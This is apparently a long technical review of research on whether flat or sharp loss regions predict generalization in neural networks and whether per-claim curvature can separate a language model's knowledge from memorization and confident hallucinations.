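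The ResNets showed a strong link between sharpness and generalization, but only among networks trained with the same data augmentation (changes to the training images, such as cropping or blending). The link can disappear when the groups are combined. Suppose two networks trained without augmentation have sharpness 1 and 2 and test errors of 10% and 12%, while two trained with it have sharpness 4 and 5 and errors of 4% and 6%. The less sharp network has the lower error within each group, but the Kendall rank correlation between sharpness and error over all four is −0.33.

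### What the learning rate explains

Sharpness in these experiments mostly reflected how the models were trained, most clearly the learning rate. Plain gradient descent is unstable at minima where the top Hessian eigenvalue exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate, a limit of 20 at a rate of 0.1 and 200 at a rate of 0.01. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness also falls as the learning rate rises, especially among models trained with the same augmentation.

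Models trained with a high learning rate tend to be flatter, but whether they generalize better depends on the task. A high learning rate often improves ResNets trained from scratch, so flatter ResNets tend to do better. CLIP has already learned useful features from a much larger dataset before fine-tuning, and a high learning rate damages them, so the flatter fine-tuned models did worse on drawings, sketches and unusually difficult photographs.

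This also weakens the early evidence. Learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay all affect the amount of noise in training, so a study that varies all four confirms the link only once, though it may seem to confirm it in several independent ways.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that any single measure could work everywhere. They consider a model that multiplies each input by the product of two weights and adds up the results. Let β be the list of these products. With a suitable choice of scaling, average-case sharpness is the sum of the absolute values in β, and worst-case sharpness is the largest absolute value.

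Which of two solutions is flatter can depend on whether we measure average-case or worst-case sharpness. For example, two solutions with four inputs, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½), have average-case sharpness 1 and 2 but worst-case sharpness 1 and ½, so the first is flatter on average and the second is flatter in the worst case. We should prefer the first kind of solution if the right answer depends on only one input, and the second if it depends on all of them equally. Choosing the right measure therefore requires knowing which kind of problem we have. Even with the right measure, the correlation between sharpness and generalization across 200 such models was about 0.8.

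### Measures that do better

Several researchers blame these failures on the measures rather than the hypothesis. da Silva and colleagues argue that adaptive sharpness fails on transformers because it doesn't account for all the ways to change an attention head's weights without changing what the head computes. They propose geodesic sharpness, which does account for them, and report stronger correlations with generalization for large vision transformers and language models than any they had seen before. This is good evidence that these symmetries had hidden part of the correlation. But even a strong correlation helps an overseer only if it has the same sign in the next family of models.

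In *Rényi Sharpness*, Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025) measure how uneven the Hessian's eigenvalues are. They divide each eigenvalue by the trace, so that the results add up to 1 like probabilities, then calculate their Rényi entropy, which is highest when all the values are equal. Rényi sharpness is the negative of this entropy. They compared it with six other measures on ResNets and vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and it had the strongest correlation with the gap between training and test loss.

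The comparison somewhat favours Zhang and colleagues' measure, Rényi entropy, which has an adjustable order, because they plotted whichever order gave the highest correlation. Their rule for predicting the best order from the shape of the eigenvalues was right in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. However, they also tuned two of the competing measures by searching for the best step size.

A different measure comes from Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*. Their soft rank is the sum, over all eigenvalues h, of

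h / (h + λ),

where λ is the strength of the weight decay used in training. With λ at 0.01, eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 0.001 contribute 0.998, 0.990 and 0.091. Soft rank therefore roughly counts the directions in which the loss is clearly curved.

They trained three kinds of small network on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with 5,000 to 20,000 training examples. Using the Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian, they found that soft rank had a correlation of 0.84 with the generalization gap, compared with 0.28 for the trace and 0.08 for the top eigenvalue. These correlations are impressive, but the networks differed in architecture, dataset and amount of training data, all of which affect the gap. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran a harder test by holding these fixed.

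Neither measure mainly reflects how steep the loss is. Multiplying every eigenvalue by 100 leaves Rényi sharpness unchanged, and it barely changes the soft rank if the eigenvalues are already well above λ. The two measures can also rank networks in opposite orders. Suppose one network has a single eigenvalue of 1, another has a hundred eigenvalues of 1, and all their other eigenvalues are zero. The first is far flatter by soft rank (about 1 against 99), but the second is flatter by Rényi sharpness (−4.6 against 0). Real networks may seldom differ in this way, but if one of these measures tracks generalization, that isn't evidence that flatness in general does.

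Soft rank does have a theory of when it should work. Shoham and colleagues prove that when the number of training examples N is large, the expected generalization gap is about the soft rank divided by N. For example, a soft rank of 500 with 10,000 examples would give a gap of 0.05. The main condition is that the model is calibrated, so that when it is 80% confident, for example, it is right 80% of the time. Its errors and confidence must also be uncorrelated with how its outputs respond to changes in the weights.

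For an uncalibrated model, the estimate is multiplied by the ratio of the model's squared error to its own uncertainty. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 99% confidence but is right only 80% of the time. Its average squared error is about 0.39 and its uncertainty is about 0.02, so the gap is roughly 20 times the soft-rank estimate. On its training data, where it gets everything right, the ratio is close to zero, so nobody could detect the problem from that data alone. Confident false answers violate the calibration condition, and they are the answers an overseer hopes to find.

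### When better models are sharper

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) compared networks trained with and without weight decay, data augmentation or sharpness-aware minimization, which are common methods for improving generalization. They used matched random seeds to train ResNets, vision transformers and an older type of image classifier called VGG. They measured sharpness in three ways, two of which are unaffected by rescaling the layers.

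The regularized networks were often sharper than the plain ones, but they did better on new data. They were also often better calibrated, more robust to corrupted images and more consistent between training runs. Among the plain ResNets and VGGs, flatter networks had smaller generalization gaps. This pattern did not appear among those trained with both augmentation and sharpness-aware minimization. Mason-Williams and colleagues compare these results to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

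They attribute the pattern to the complexity of what a network has learned. In one experiment with artificial data, they moved two classes closer together, so the networks had to draw a tighter boundary between them. The networks became sharper but still classified new points perfectly. A sharp region can therefore reflect a precise distinction that the task requires. Knowledge often consists of such distinctions, such as which of two similarly named films a director made.

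Confidence probably explains part of the result too. An unregularized network can keep raising the probability it assigns to its training answers long after it gets them all right, which lowers its curvature. Weight decay and augmentation limit this, so the unregularized network would look flatter because it is overconfident.

*Are Flat Minima an Illusion?*, from 2026, argues that "weakness" explains generalization and flatness does not. Weakness measures how many ways of completing the data are compatible with the function a network has learned, and it stays the same if that function is written with different weights. Across 100 networks trained on MNIST, generalization had a correlation of 0.374 with weakness and −0.226 with sharpness. If the negative sign means that sharper networks generalized worse, the usual link between flatness and generalization still appears in these results, though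 weakly.

The same work found that the advantage from choosing a particular batch size on MNIST shrank from 1.6 percentage points with 2,000 training examples to 0.02 with 60,000, and concluded that a quantity whose predictive power depends on the amount of data can't be a cause. That doesn't follow, because with 60,000 examples almost any reasonable network classifies nearly all the digits correctly, so no cause could improve accuracy much.

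A small dataset can also make almost any network that fits it look flat in most directions, whatever the network has learned. In a model with one output and squared error, each training example that the model fits exactly adds at most one curved direction. If such a model has a million weights and fits a hundred examples exactly, at least 999,900 directions are flat.

### Flat networks that only memorize

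Flatness doesn't guarantee that a network generalizes well. Wen and colleagues (2023) studied simple two-layer networks and found that, for some architectures and data, some of the flattest possible solutions generalize badly. For other architectures and data, they proved that the flattest solutions do generalize.

*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) compares two networks on a task where each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the first two. One network memorizes the training examples, using a separate neuron for each that responds only to that exact input, and outputs zero for everything else. The other learns the rule with four neurons, one for each combination of the first two numbers, and gets every input right.

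Harwani proves that the two networks have the same trace. With ten numbers per input and the simplest choice of scale, the trace is 12 for both. The networks differ in the size of their weights. With 100 training examples, the squared weights add up to 9,200 in the memorizing network and 16 in the other.

The top eigenvalue is even more misleading. By our calculation from Harwani's formulas, it is 0.12 for the memorizing network and at least 1 for the network that learned the rule. Disturbing a memorizing neuron barely affects the average loss because each one handles only one example in a hundred. Each neuron in the other network handles about a quarter of the examples, so disturbing it raises the loss much more. Sharing a mechanism between many cases therefore makes this network sharper on average, contrary to the second premise.

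These examples are artificial, but the same thing happens in trained networks. The evidence comes from grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data, does badly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly starts to generalize. Researchers can therefore observe memorization and generalization at different times in the same network.

In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock. They tracked an approximation of relative flatness, a measure that is low when the loss is flat. It stayed high while the network was memorizing and dropped sharply around the time the network began to generalize. Another proposed sign of generalization, the clustering of a network's internal representations by answer, had already begun during memorization.

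Han and colleagues then altered training to prevent clustering, and the networks still generalized well. When they instead pushed networks toward sharp solutions, generalization took much longer, including in image classifiers and pre-trained language models that don't usually show grokking. The clustering experiment shows that adding just any penalty to training doesn't cause this delay. They conclude that flatness may be necessary for generalization.

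Harwani tested whether flatness is enough for generalization by training networks on modular addition with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), weight decay, both or neither. SAM is a training method that seeks flat regions. These are the average results for a one-layer transformer adding numbers modulo 113.

| Training | Runs that generalized | Accuracy on new sums | Top eigenvalue | Relative flatness (lower is flatter) |
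|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 0 of 5 | 31% | 0.0021 | 48.0 |
| SAM at its weakest setting | 0 of 5 | 31% | 0.0007 | 8.8 |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.055 | 9.2 |

None of the 180 runs that used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) alone generalized, on any task or at any network size or SAM strength, although they reached the flattest solutions. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% generalized.

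The table also helps to reconcile the two studies. The networks that generalized were flatter than those trained with neither method when measured by relative flatness, as Han and colleagues would expect. But the SAM networks were just as flat by that measure and had only memorized. The networks that generalized were the sharpest when measured by the top eigenvalue, about 80 times as sharp as the SAM networks. Relative flatness also varied widely between runs, and Harwani notes that the approximation changes with a network's confidence even when its answers don't.

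The flattest of these networks had only memorized their training examples. The result is limited because the networks had fewer than half a million weights and learned only one kind of sum. But it shows that flatter networks don't always generalize better, even in a simple case.

### Does making a model flatter help?

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is the main tool for testing whether flatness causes generalization. At each step, it finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest, moves the weights a short distance ρ that way, and calculates the gradient there. It then uses that gradient to update the original weights. This penalizes solutions with high loss nearby, but takes about twice the computation of ordinary training.

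SAM often works well for images. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it raised a large image classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 81.5% to 83.6%. Eigen-SAM, which targets the top eigenvalue more directly, reached only 82.8%, and on two smaller networks it was no better than ordinary SAM. If SAM worked by lowering that eigenvalue, Eigen-SAM should have done better than SAM. Harwani also cites Kaur and colleagues (2022), who found that SAM lowered the top eigenvalue without improving generalization.

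Mason-Williams and colleagues found that SAM's benefits often came with greater sharpness by their measures. In some cases Wen and colleagues studied, SAM found solutions that generalized, while other, equally flat solutions didn't. SAM must therefore do something besides reduce sharpness, so its success can't show that flatness causes better generalization.

Results from language models give more reason for caution. *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (Singh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2025) found that SAM often made language models worse, because it mainly changed the scale of their output scores. SAM needed modification to be useful. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that SAM helped at a later stage of training, when a model learns from rewards for answers that a program can check. Such training can narrow a model's answers to those it already favoured, and SAM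 reduced this effect.

Harwani's experiments suggest a more limited causal role for sharpness. Adding SAM to weight decay made networks generalize up to four times sooner, counted in passes through the training data. In theory, this happens because SAM lowers the highest learning rate at which a network can stay near a minimum. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a curvature of 3, plain gradient descent halves the distance to the minimum at each step. SAM acts as if the curvature were higher, say 4.8, so each step increases the distance by 40% and the network moves away. Weight decay gradually pushes a memorizing network into regions where this happens. SAM can then drive the network out sooner, but where the network ends up depends on the weight decay.

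Some evidence still favours flatness as a cause. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) describes 2023 experiments with training methods that use no gradients and depend only on how flat the loss surface is. These methods also found solutions that generalized well. Together with the delays that Han and colleagues produced, this suggests that flatness can help in some settings, although nothing so far shows that it is enough on its own.

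### When the link holds

Sharpness tracks generalization most reliably among image classifiers with the same architecture, data and training method, particularly when they have little regularization. Within such a group, a flatter network usually has a smaller generalization gap. The correlation often disappears or reverses when the group includes different training methods. It has been weakest for transformers, though that could change if geodesic sharpness turns out to work more widely.

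Flatness can guarantee generalization under stronger conditions. The guarantee in *Relative Flatness and Generalization* requires training data that represents new data well, and right answers that stay the same when a network's features change slightly. Han and colleagues stress that a flat network without representative features doesn't generalize. Even when a guarantee exists, it may be too weak to use. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* proves that, for two-layer networks, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026) shows that flatness protects a network against deliberate disturbances only close to the inputs where the flatness was measured.

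An overseer can therefore treat the second premise as a tendency at most, and only within a family of models where someone has already compared the same sharpness measure with performance on new data. A language model's developer could run that comparison on several versions of the model trained in the same way. An outside auditor with a single model usually can't, and would have to rely on results from other models, where the relationship between sharpness and performance might even run in the opposite direction.

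## From a model's average to a single claim

Among networks that share an architecture, data and training method, the flatter ones often do better on new data. But an overseer with one model wants to know which of its answers the model knows. The fourth premise, that the link between flatness and performance also holds for individual claims, would let the overseer use flatness to find out, but comparisons between models can't establish that premise.

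Suppose three models answer the same ten questions, and we measure the trace of the Hessian for every answer.

| Model | Right answers | Trace for each right answer | Trace for each wrong answer | Average trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1.9 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 9 | 9.1 |

Suppose that models with flatter loss on average answer more questions correctly, but that within each model the loss is flatter for wrong answers than for right ones. An overseer who trusted each model's flattest answers would then always pick wrong ones. The overseer would be committing what statisticians call the ecological fallacy, which is drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. Real models may not behave like this, but a correlation between model averages is compatible with either the right or the wrong answers being flatter within each model.

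The top eigenvalue is even less informative about single claims than the trace is. The trace of the average Hessian equals the average of the claims' traces, but its top eigenvalue can be much smaller than any single claim's. If a thousand claims each have one nonzero eigenvalue of 1, all in perpendicular directions, the top eigenvalue of the average is 0.001.

### Memorized images are sharp

A single example has no generalization gap, so researchers need another way to judge what a network has learned about it. In 2019 Vitaly Feldman proposed a memorization score that compares networks trained with and without the example:

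memorization = P(assigned label, trained with it) − P(assigned label, trained without it).

If networks that saw a photograph in training give it the assigned label 95% of the time, and networks that didn't see it do so 15% of the time, the score is 0.8. By this measure, a correct answer about an obscure birthday is almost pure memorization, even if the model knows the date. Feldman and Zhang later had to train thousands of networks to calculate the scores for two image datasets.

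Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, looked for a substitute that needs less computation. They randomly moved every pixel of an image up or down by 0.001 and measured how much the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels changed. They averaged the squared change over ten random nudges and over every pass through the training data. The result is roughly proportional to the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the pixels, not the weights.

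With one training run, these curvature scores had a cosine similarity to the memorization scores of 0.82 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and 0.72 on ImageNet. Those figures are less impressive than they look because cosine similarity, unlike correlation, can be high for unrelated lists. Two lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Unrelated scores should have a lower similarity here because most images have low curvature and a few have very high curvature, but an ordinary correlation would have been easier to interpret.

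Garg and colleagues' test with wrong labels is more convincing. They randomly changed the labels of some training images and trained networks until the networks had memorized the wrong labels. A mislabelled image then resembles a confident false answer. The table shows the AUROC, which here is the chance that a score ranks a random mislabelled image above a random correctly labelled one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

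| Dataset | Share of labels changed | Low confidence | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | 10% | 0.961 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.842 | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.815 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 0.850 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 0.834 | 0.843 |

This supports the fourth premise, at least for images, because curvature identified individual errors better than confidence did. Its advantage nearly disappeared on CIFAR-100 when 10% of the labels were wrong. At that error rate, a method designed to find labelling errors did slightly better than curvature on both CIFAR datasets.

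However, many of the images with the highest curvature had correct labels. Some were unusual, such as oddly shaped handbags, and others were ambiguous. When Garg and colleagues trained without weight decay, 36 of the 60 highest-curvature CIFAR-100 images belonged to pairs of duplicates with different labels. One photograph was labeled both "girl" and "baby", and both could be right. High curvature was a sign of an unusual image or conflicting labels in the training data, and only sometimes of a wrong label.

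An overseer would also find it hard to copy the averaging over training, since most overseers have only the final checkpoint. Late in training, curvature fell as the networks grew more confident, and it matched the memorization scores less well, so this problem is greatest at the final checkpoint. The curvature of images outside the training set kept rising, however, so high curvature may just mean that the network has never seen the example.

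### A bound for one example, tested on groups

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, give a theoretical reason for the connection. Under several assumptions about the training method and data, they prove that with high probability

memorization of an example ≤ (its average curvature) / L + c,

where L is the largest possible loss and c is the same for every example. The curvature is again with respect to the input, and it comes from networks trained without the example.

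Since this is an upper limit, an example can have high curvature without being memorized. Low curvature rules out heavy memorization only if c is small. One part of c is almost four times the number of training examples, multiplied by the generalization gap and divided by L. With 50,000 examples and a gap of 1% of L, that part is about 2,000. Memorization scores never exceed 1, so the bound would not rule out any score in that case.

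The experiments are more encouraging than the bound, but they concern groups of images. Ravikumar and colleagues averaged each image's curvature over 1,000 networks for CIFAR-100 and 100 for ImageNet. They sorted the images into 50 bins by memorization score, then plotted each bin's average score against the highest curvature in that bin. The points fell close to a line. Because the plot leaves out every other image in each bin, it can't show how often one curvature reading from one network would mislead an overseer.

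### A measure that works for the model but not the image

In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the same measure on whole models and on single examples. A diffusion model generates images by gradually removing noise. If it trains for too long on too few images, it starts to reproduce them. Sule and colleagues trained such models on 128 to 10,240 images and tracked the share of generated images that were near-copies of training images.

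Average curvature helped show when a model was memorizing its training images. In models trained on photographs of faces, the average curvature of training images and of held-out images rose together at first, then separated at about the time copying accelerated. In models trained on ImageNet, the average curvature of held-out images fell to a minimum, then rose as copying became widespread. The loss on held-out images kept falling throughout, so it didn't reveal the copying. The method still needs work, because the ImageNet models were already memorizing heavily when the proposed signal to stop training peaked.

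The curvature of a single image was much less useful. When copying began, the copied images had higher curvature as a group than the others. Once memorization was heavy, the model copied every training image, some far more often than others, but an image's curvature didn't predict how often the model copied it.

Sule and colleagues therefore asked instead how much the loss on an image changes if the image is removed from the training data. They derived a bound on this change that depends on the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the training data and on its curvature in a model trained without it. In a test that left out ten heavily copied images, this curvature roughly followed the change in loss until the models became severely overfitted. To use this approach on a language model, an overseer would have to retrain the model without the claim.

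### How averaging reverses the order

Merullo and colleagues studied language models by averaging curvature over a large body of text. They argue that averaging reverses the usual relationship between memorization and sharpness. A memorized passage may be very sharp in some direction, but that direction looks flat on average because few other texts use it. A general mechanism is only moderately sharp for any one text, but its average curvature is higher because many texts depend on it.

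Here is an invented example with 1,000 texts. Each row is a direction in weight space that supports one thing the model has learned.

| What the direction supports | Texts that use it | Curvature for each of those texts | Average over all 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general rule | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| A fact | 20 | 10 | 0.2 |
| A memorized passage | 1 | 50 | 0.05 |

Curvature is highest along the passage's direction and lowest along the rule's when measured on the texts that use each direction, but the order is reversed in the averages.

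Averaging dilutes the directions specific to single examples. Merullo and colleagues write that these directions "largely cancel" in the average, but they measure curvature with the Fisher matrix, whose contributions can't cancel because they are never negative along any direction. The passage's 50 becomes 0.05 only because we divide it by 1,000.

Merullo and colleagues measured only the averages. They rely on earlier work for evidence that single memorized examples are sharp. That work includes the image studies, which slightly changed the inputs. They consider the difference between curvature in the inputs and in the weights unimportant here, but the two can rank examples differently. The test on mislabelled digits in *Interpreting Complexity* is better support because it varied the weights.

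### How K-FAC estimates the average

A weight matrix W in a language model takes a list of numbers a, called activations, and outputs Wa. Let g be the gradient of the log-probability of the next token with respect to that output. The gradient with respect to the weight in row i and column j is then gᵢaⱼ. The Fisher matrix for W averages the products of all pairs of these gradients. If W has 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, it has 40 million weights, and its Fisher matrix has 1.6 quadrillion entries.

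K-FAC, or Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, is a shortcut that James Martens and Roger Grosse published in 2015 to speed up training. It replaces that matrix with two much smaller ones:

F ≈ G ⊗ A,

where G is the average of ggᵀ, A is the average of aaᵀ, and ⊗ means that each entry of G multiplies a full copy of A. In this example, A and G have 116 million entries between them. The approximation would be exact if the activations were statistically independent of the gradients.

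Merullo and colleagues used K-FAC to find the flat directions in a model and remove them, in four steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model, and record the activations entering each matrix to compute A.
2. Sample next tokens from the model's own predictions, and record the resulting gradients to compute G. Nobody has to label the text.
3. Find the eigenvectors of A and G. Each pair, with u from G and v from A, gives a direction uvᵀ in weight space. Its curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues.
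4. Write W as a sum of these directions. Keep the sharpest ones until they account for 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

For example, if A has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and G has eigenvalues 3 and 0.5, the four directions have curvatures 12, 3, 2 and 0.5. The first accounts for 69% of the total, so the edit keeps it and removes the other three.

Rescaling a channel changes G, so the edit could remove different directions from an equivalent model.

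### What survives without the flat directions

The main experiment used OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with public training data. Merullo and colleagues edited two matrices in each of three layers, out of 32. They counted a passage from the training data as memorized if the model, given 64 tokens, could reproduce the next 48 exactly. They also tested famous quotations, which they hadn't used to choose the settings.

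The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept, with one example of each kind of task.

| Kind of task | Performance kept | Example | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% to 81.2% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% | TriviaQA with the relevant article | 76.0% to 72.0% |
| Closed-book facts | 74–86% | TriviaQA from memory | 78.0% to 64.8% |
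| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K word problems | 67.5% to 44.7% |
| Memorized text | 3–16% | Famous quotations | 99.9% to 16.1% |

After the edit, accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell by 13 percentage points when the model had to remember the answer but by only 4 when it could read the answer in an article. The edit therefore harmed recall much more than the ability to understand a question.

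The edited model did worse at mathematics mainly because it made arithmetic mistakes. In one problem, it correctly worked out that it had to add 20, 80 and 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. This is surprising if the model uses a general method for many different sums. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized sums or use specialized directions to calculate precisely.

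The ranges cover a selection of tasks, and some other tasks fall outside them. The model kept only 40% of its original accuracy on one test of multi-step arithmetic, and 88% on a test of following directions, which needs little factual knowledge. The edit also raised the average loss on ordinary text by about 0.18 per token, so it did some general damage.

It isn't clear how much of the effect depends on curvature. Merullo and colleagues also tried removing the weakest components of the weight matrices using singular value decomposition (SVD), which doesn't use the data or the loss. In the 7B model, SVD left 3.0% of the memorized training passages and 17.5% of the quotations intact, compared with 3.4% and 16.1% for K-FAC, and did slightly less damage to ordinary text. In a smaller model, K-FAC did clearly better on quotations, leaving 27.7% intact compared with 39.6% for SVD. The weakest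 components may overlap with the flattest directions, but they didn't test this directly.

K-FAC had a clearer advantage in an image classifier trained with 10% of its labels wrong. Before the edit, the classifier gave 81.6% of the mislabelled images their wrong labels and 10.5% their true ones. Afterwards, those figures were 3.5% and 66.5%, and accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Singular value decomposition removed just as many wrong labels but recovered only 58.9% of the true ones. Flat directions did hold falsehoods here, but the wrong labels were random and had no support from other images, unlike a widespread misconception, which has plenty of support.

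### Which facts the edit removed

Merullo and colleagues also compared 26 kinds of fact, such as a country's capital. Accuracy on common kinds, including countries' largest cities and bands' lead singers, changed by at most a few percentage points. Accuracy on one of the rarest, a company's chief executive, fell by 78% relative to the original model.

This suggests that a fact is more likely to survive if it appears often in the training data, but the comparison is indirect. Merullo and colleagues ordered the relations by how often an earlier OLMo model, trained on different data, represented them in a simple linear form, which only roughly follows frequency. Chief executives also change, so texts from different years name different people, which might make these facts fragile even if they were common.

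Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate about why some tasks depend more on flat directions. Those directions might contain precise, sophisticated mechanisms that few texts need, as well as memorized material. K-FAC is also an approximation, and its estimates of the smallest eigenvalues may be numerically unstable. The researchers don't claim to have erased any memories, since further training could bring them back. Goodfire, the company where they work, calls the method "not yet mature" in its summary, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, and warns that the edits can be heavy-handed.

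### The average depends on the data

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, checked the reversal without K-FAC, using small image classifiers for which they could calculate each layer's exact Fisher matrix. They trained one classifier on ordinary photographs and 500 randomly labelled images of random noise. When they kept only the 45 or so sharpest directions in its first layer, it classified photographs almost as well as before but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, accuracy on photographs and noise rose together as they restored directions, so no cutoff could separate the two kinds of image.

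Another classifier was trained on photographs, 10% of which had wrong labels. This is closer to the overseer's problem, because false answers are usually answers to ordinary questions, not to noise. In the first layer, the mislabelled and correctly labelled photographs contributed to sharp and flat directions in the same proportion. Removing flat directions still made the classifier stop predicting some of the wrong labels, so the two groups differed, but the separation was weaker.

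The result also depended on which photographs went into the average. When Bernstein and colleagues calculated the Fisher matrix from only the correctly labelled photographs, the sharp directions across the whole network mostly supported the correct labels. When they included the mislabelled ones, this pattern no longer held for the whole network, though it did in some individual layers. An overseer who wanted the clearer pattern would first have to remove the false claims from the data, which requires the knowledge that curvature is supposed to provide.

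Bernstein and colleagues also studied single images by removing the weight-space directions in which one image's own Fisher matrix was sharpest. The model stopped predicting the assigned label more often for noise images than for photographs, and it gave mislabelled photographs their true labels more often than the false ones. This is good evidence that memorized examples depend heavily on their own sharp directions. But those directions also affect other noise images, since removing nine of them for one noise image lowered accuracy across all the noise images from 100% to an average of 75.6%.

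All these networks were small, and Bernstein and colleagues warn that the pattern may change in larger ones. They also point out that removing a direction can change the weights a lot, while curvature describes the effect of a small change. A claim that disappears after such an edit needn't be sharp in the ordinary sense.

### What one reading would mean

An overseer who hears that a claim is "flat" therefore has to ask what was averaged, because the word can support opposite conclusions. Liew and colleagues would take a flat loss on the claim itself as a sign of knowledge. But if the claim depends on directions that are flat on average, Merullo and colleagues' results suggest that it is closer to recitation.

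For an average over many texts, the curvature along a direction is

(share of texts that use it) × (average curvature for those texts).

Neither factor measures whether a claim is true. In the invented example, if 200 texts used the fact instead of 20, its average curvature would rise from 0.2 to 2, making it sharper than the general rule. A misconception used in the same number of texts, with the same curvature in each, would have the same average. The average also depends on which texts are included. A fact about a rare disease would look much sharper in an average over medical journals than over the whole web.

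Even with an agreed set of texts, there is no obvious cutoff between knowledge and memorization. Closed-book facts fell between reasoning and recitation in how much was lost, and different kinds of fact ranged from almost unaffected to mostly lost. These results are also averages over many questions, so when a model keeps 83% of its accuracy on TriviaQA, we can't tell from that figure which answers it lost or whether their curvature could have predicted the loss.

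The simplest explanation for most of these findings is that curvature reflects how often and how widely a model uses something it has learned. But an overseer with access to the training data, which is available for OLMo-2, could count the texts that state a claim. To show that curvature adds any information, researchers would need to compare true and false claims that appear equally often, in equally varied texts, and that the model states with equal confidence.

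## The direct test: are facts flat and confident errors sharp?

Liew and colleagues come closest to making this comparison. They measured sharpness around 100 individual answers from one language model, Llama 3 8B, and found that its confident wrong answers were, on average, sharper than its confident right ones. This is the most direct evidence so far for the fourth premise. But they didn't match the right and wrong answers for confidence, and even a small gap in confidence could produce much of the difference in sharpness.

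By sharpness they mean the top eigenvalue of the Hessian for a single answer.

### How the method works

Calculating the top eigenvalue for every answer would take too long, so they use a faster substitute called Embedding-Perturbed Gradient Sensitivity, or EPGS. It has five steps:

1. Record the model's most likely answer to a question, such as "The director of *Inception* was Christopher Nolan".
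2. Use a separate program to find the main name in the answer, and calculate the loss on that name only.
3. Calculate the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights in the model's last block. This is the clean gradient.
4. Add random noise to the embeddings of the question, and calculate the gradient for the same name again.
5. Combine the two gradients into a score:

S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos θ),

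where ‖g‖ is the length of the clean gradient and θ is the angle between the clean gradient and the noisy one. A high score is a sign of a hallucination. Nobody has to supply the right answer.

Suppose the last block had only two weights and the clean gradient were (3, 4), which has length 5. If the noise changes the gradient to (4, 3), the cosine between the two gradients is 0.96 and the score is 5 × (1 − 0.96) = 0.2. If the noise changes it to (−4, 3), the gradients are at right angles, so the cosine is 0 and the score is 5.

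Real scores are larger. Llama 3 8B correctly answered that the Scottish Parliament has 73 constituency members, with a score of 3.8. It wrongly named Oracle instead of Ceefax as the world's first teletext service, with a score of 87.3.

### Results on confident errors

To find stubborn hallucinations, Liew and colleagues sampled five more answers to each question and kept only the questions where the answers largely agreed in meaning. They then compared EPGS with six other detectors. The table shows each detector's AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia articles, and Natural Questions contains real Google searches.

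| Model | Questions | EPGS | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA | 0.698 | 0.687 |
| Llama 2 7B | SQuAD | 0.737 | 0.622 |
| Llama 2 7B | Natural Questions | 0.702 | 0.675 |
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.719 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3 8B | SQuAD | 0.782 | 0.664 |
| Llama 3 8B | Natural Questions | 0.766 | 0.761 |

EPGS came first every time, by about 12 points on SQuAD but less than 3 points elsewhere. The second-place method varied, so EPGS was also more reliable than any other single method.

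The last row shows a problem with the test. Discrete semantic entropy, the other detector in that row, measures how much the sampled answers disagree in meaning. It would have scored about 0.5 if the models had always answered these questions consistently. It scored 0.761, so the filter left in many answers that the models didn't give very consistently.

On unfiltered questions, EPGS beat the same detectors in all 12 combinations of three models and four datasets. For this comparison, Liew and colleagues labelled an answer as right if BERTScore rated it similar in meaning to a reference answer. When they instead labelled answers by how many words they shared with the reference, EPGS came first in only 6 combinations.

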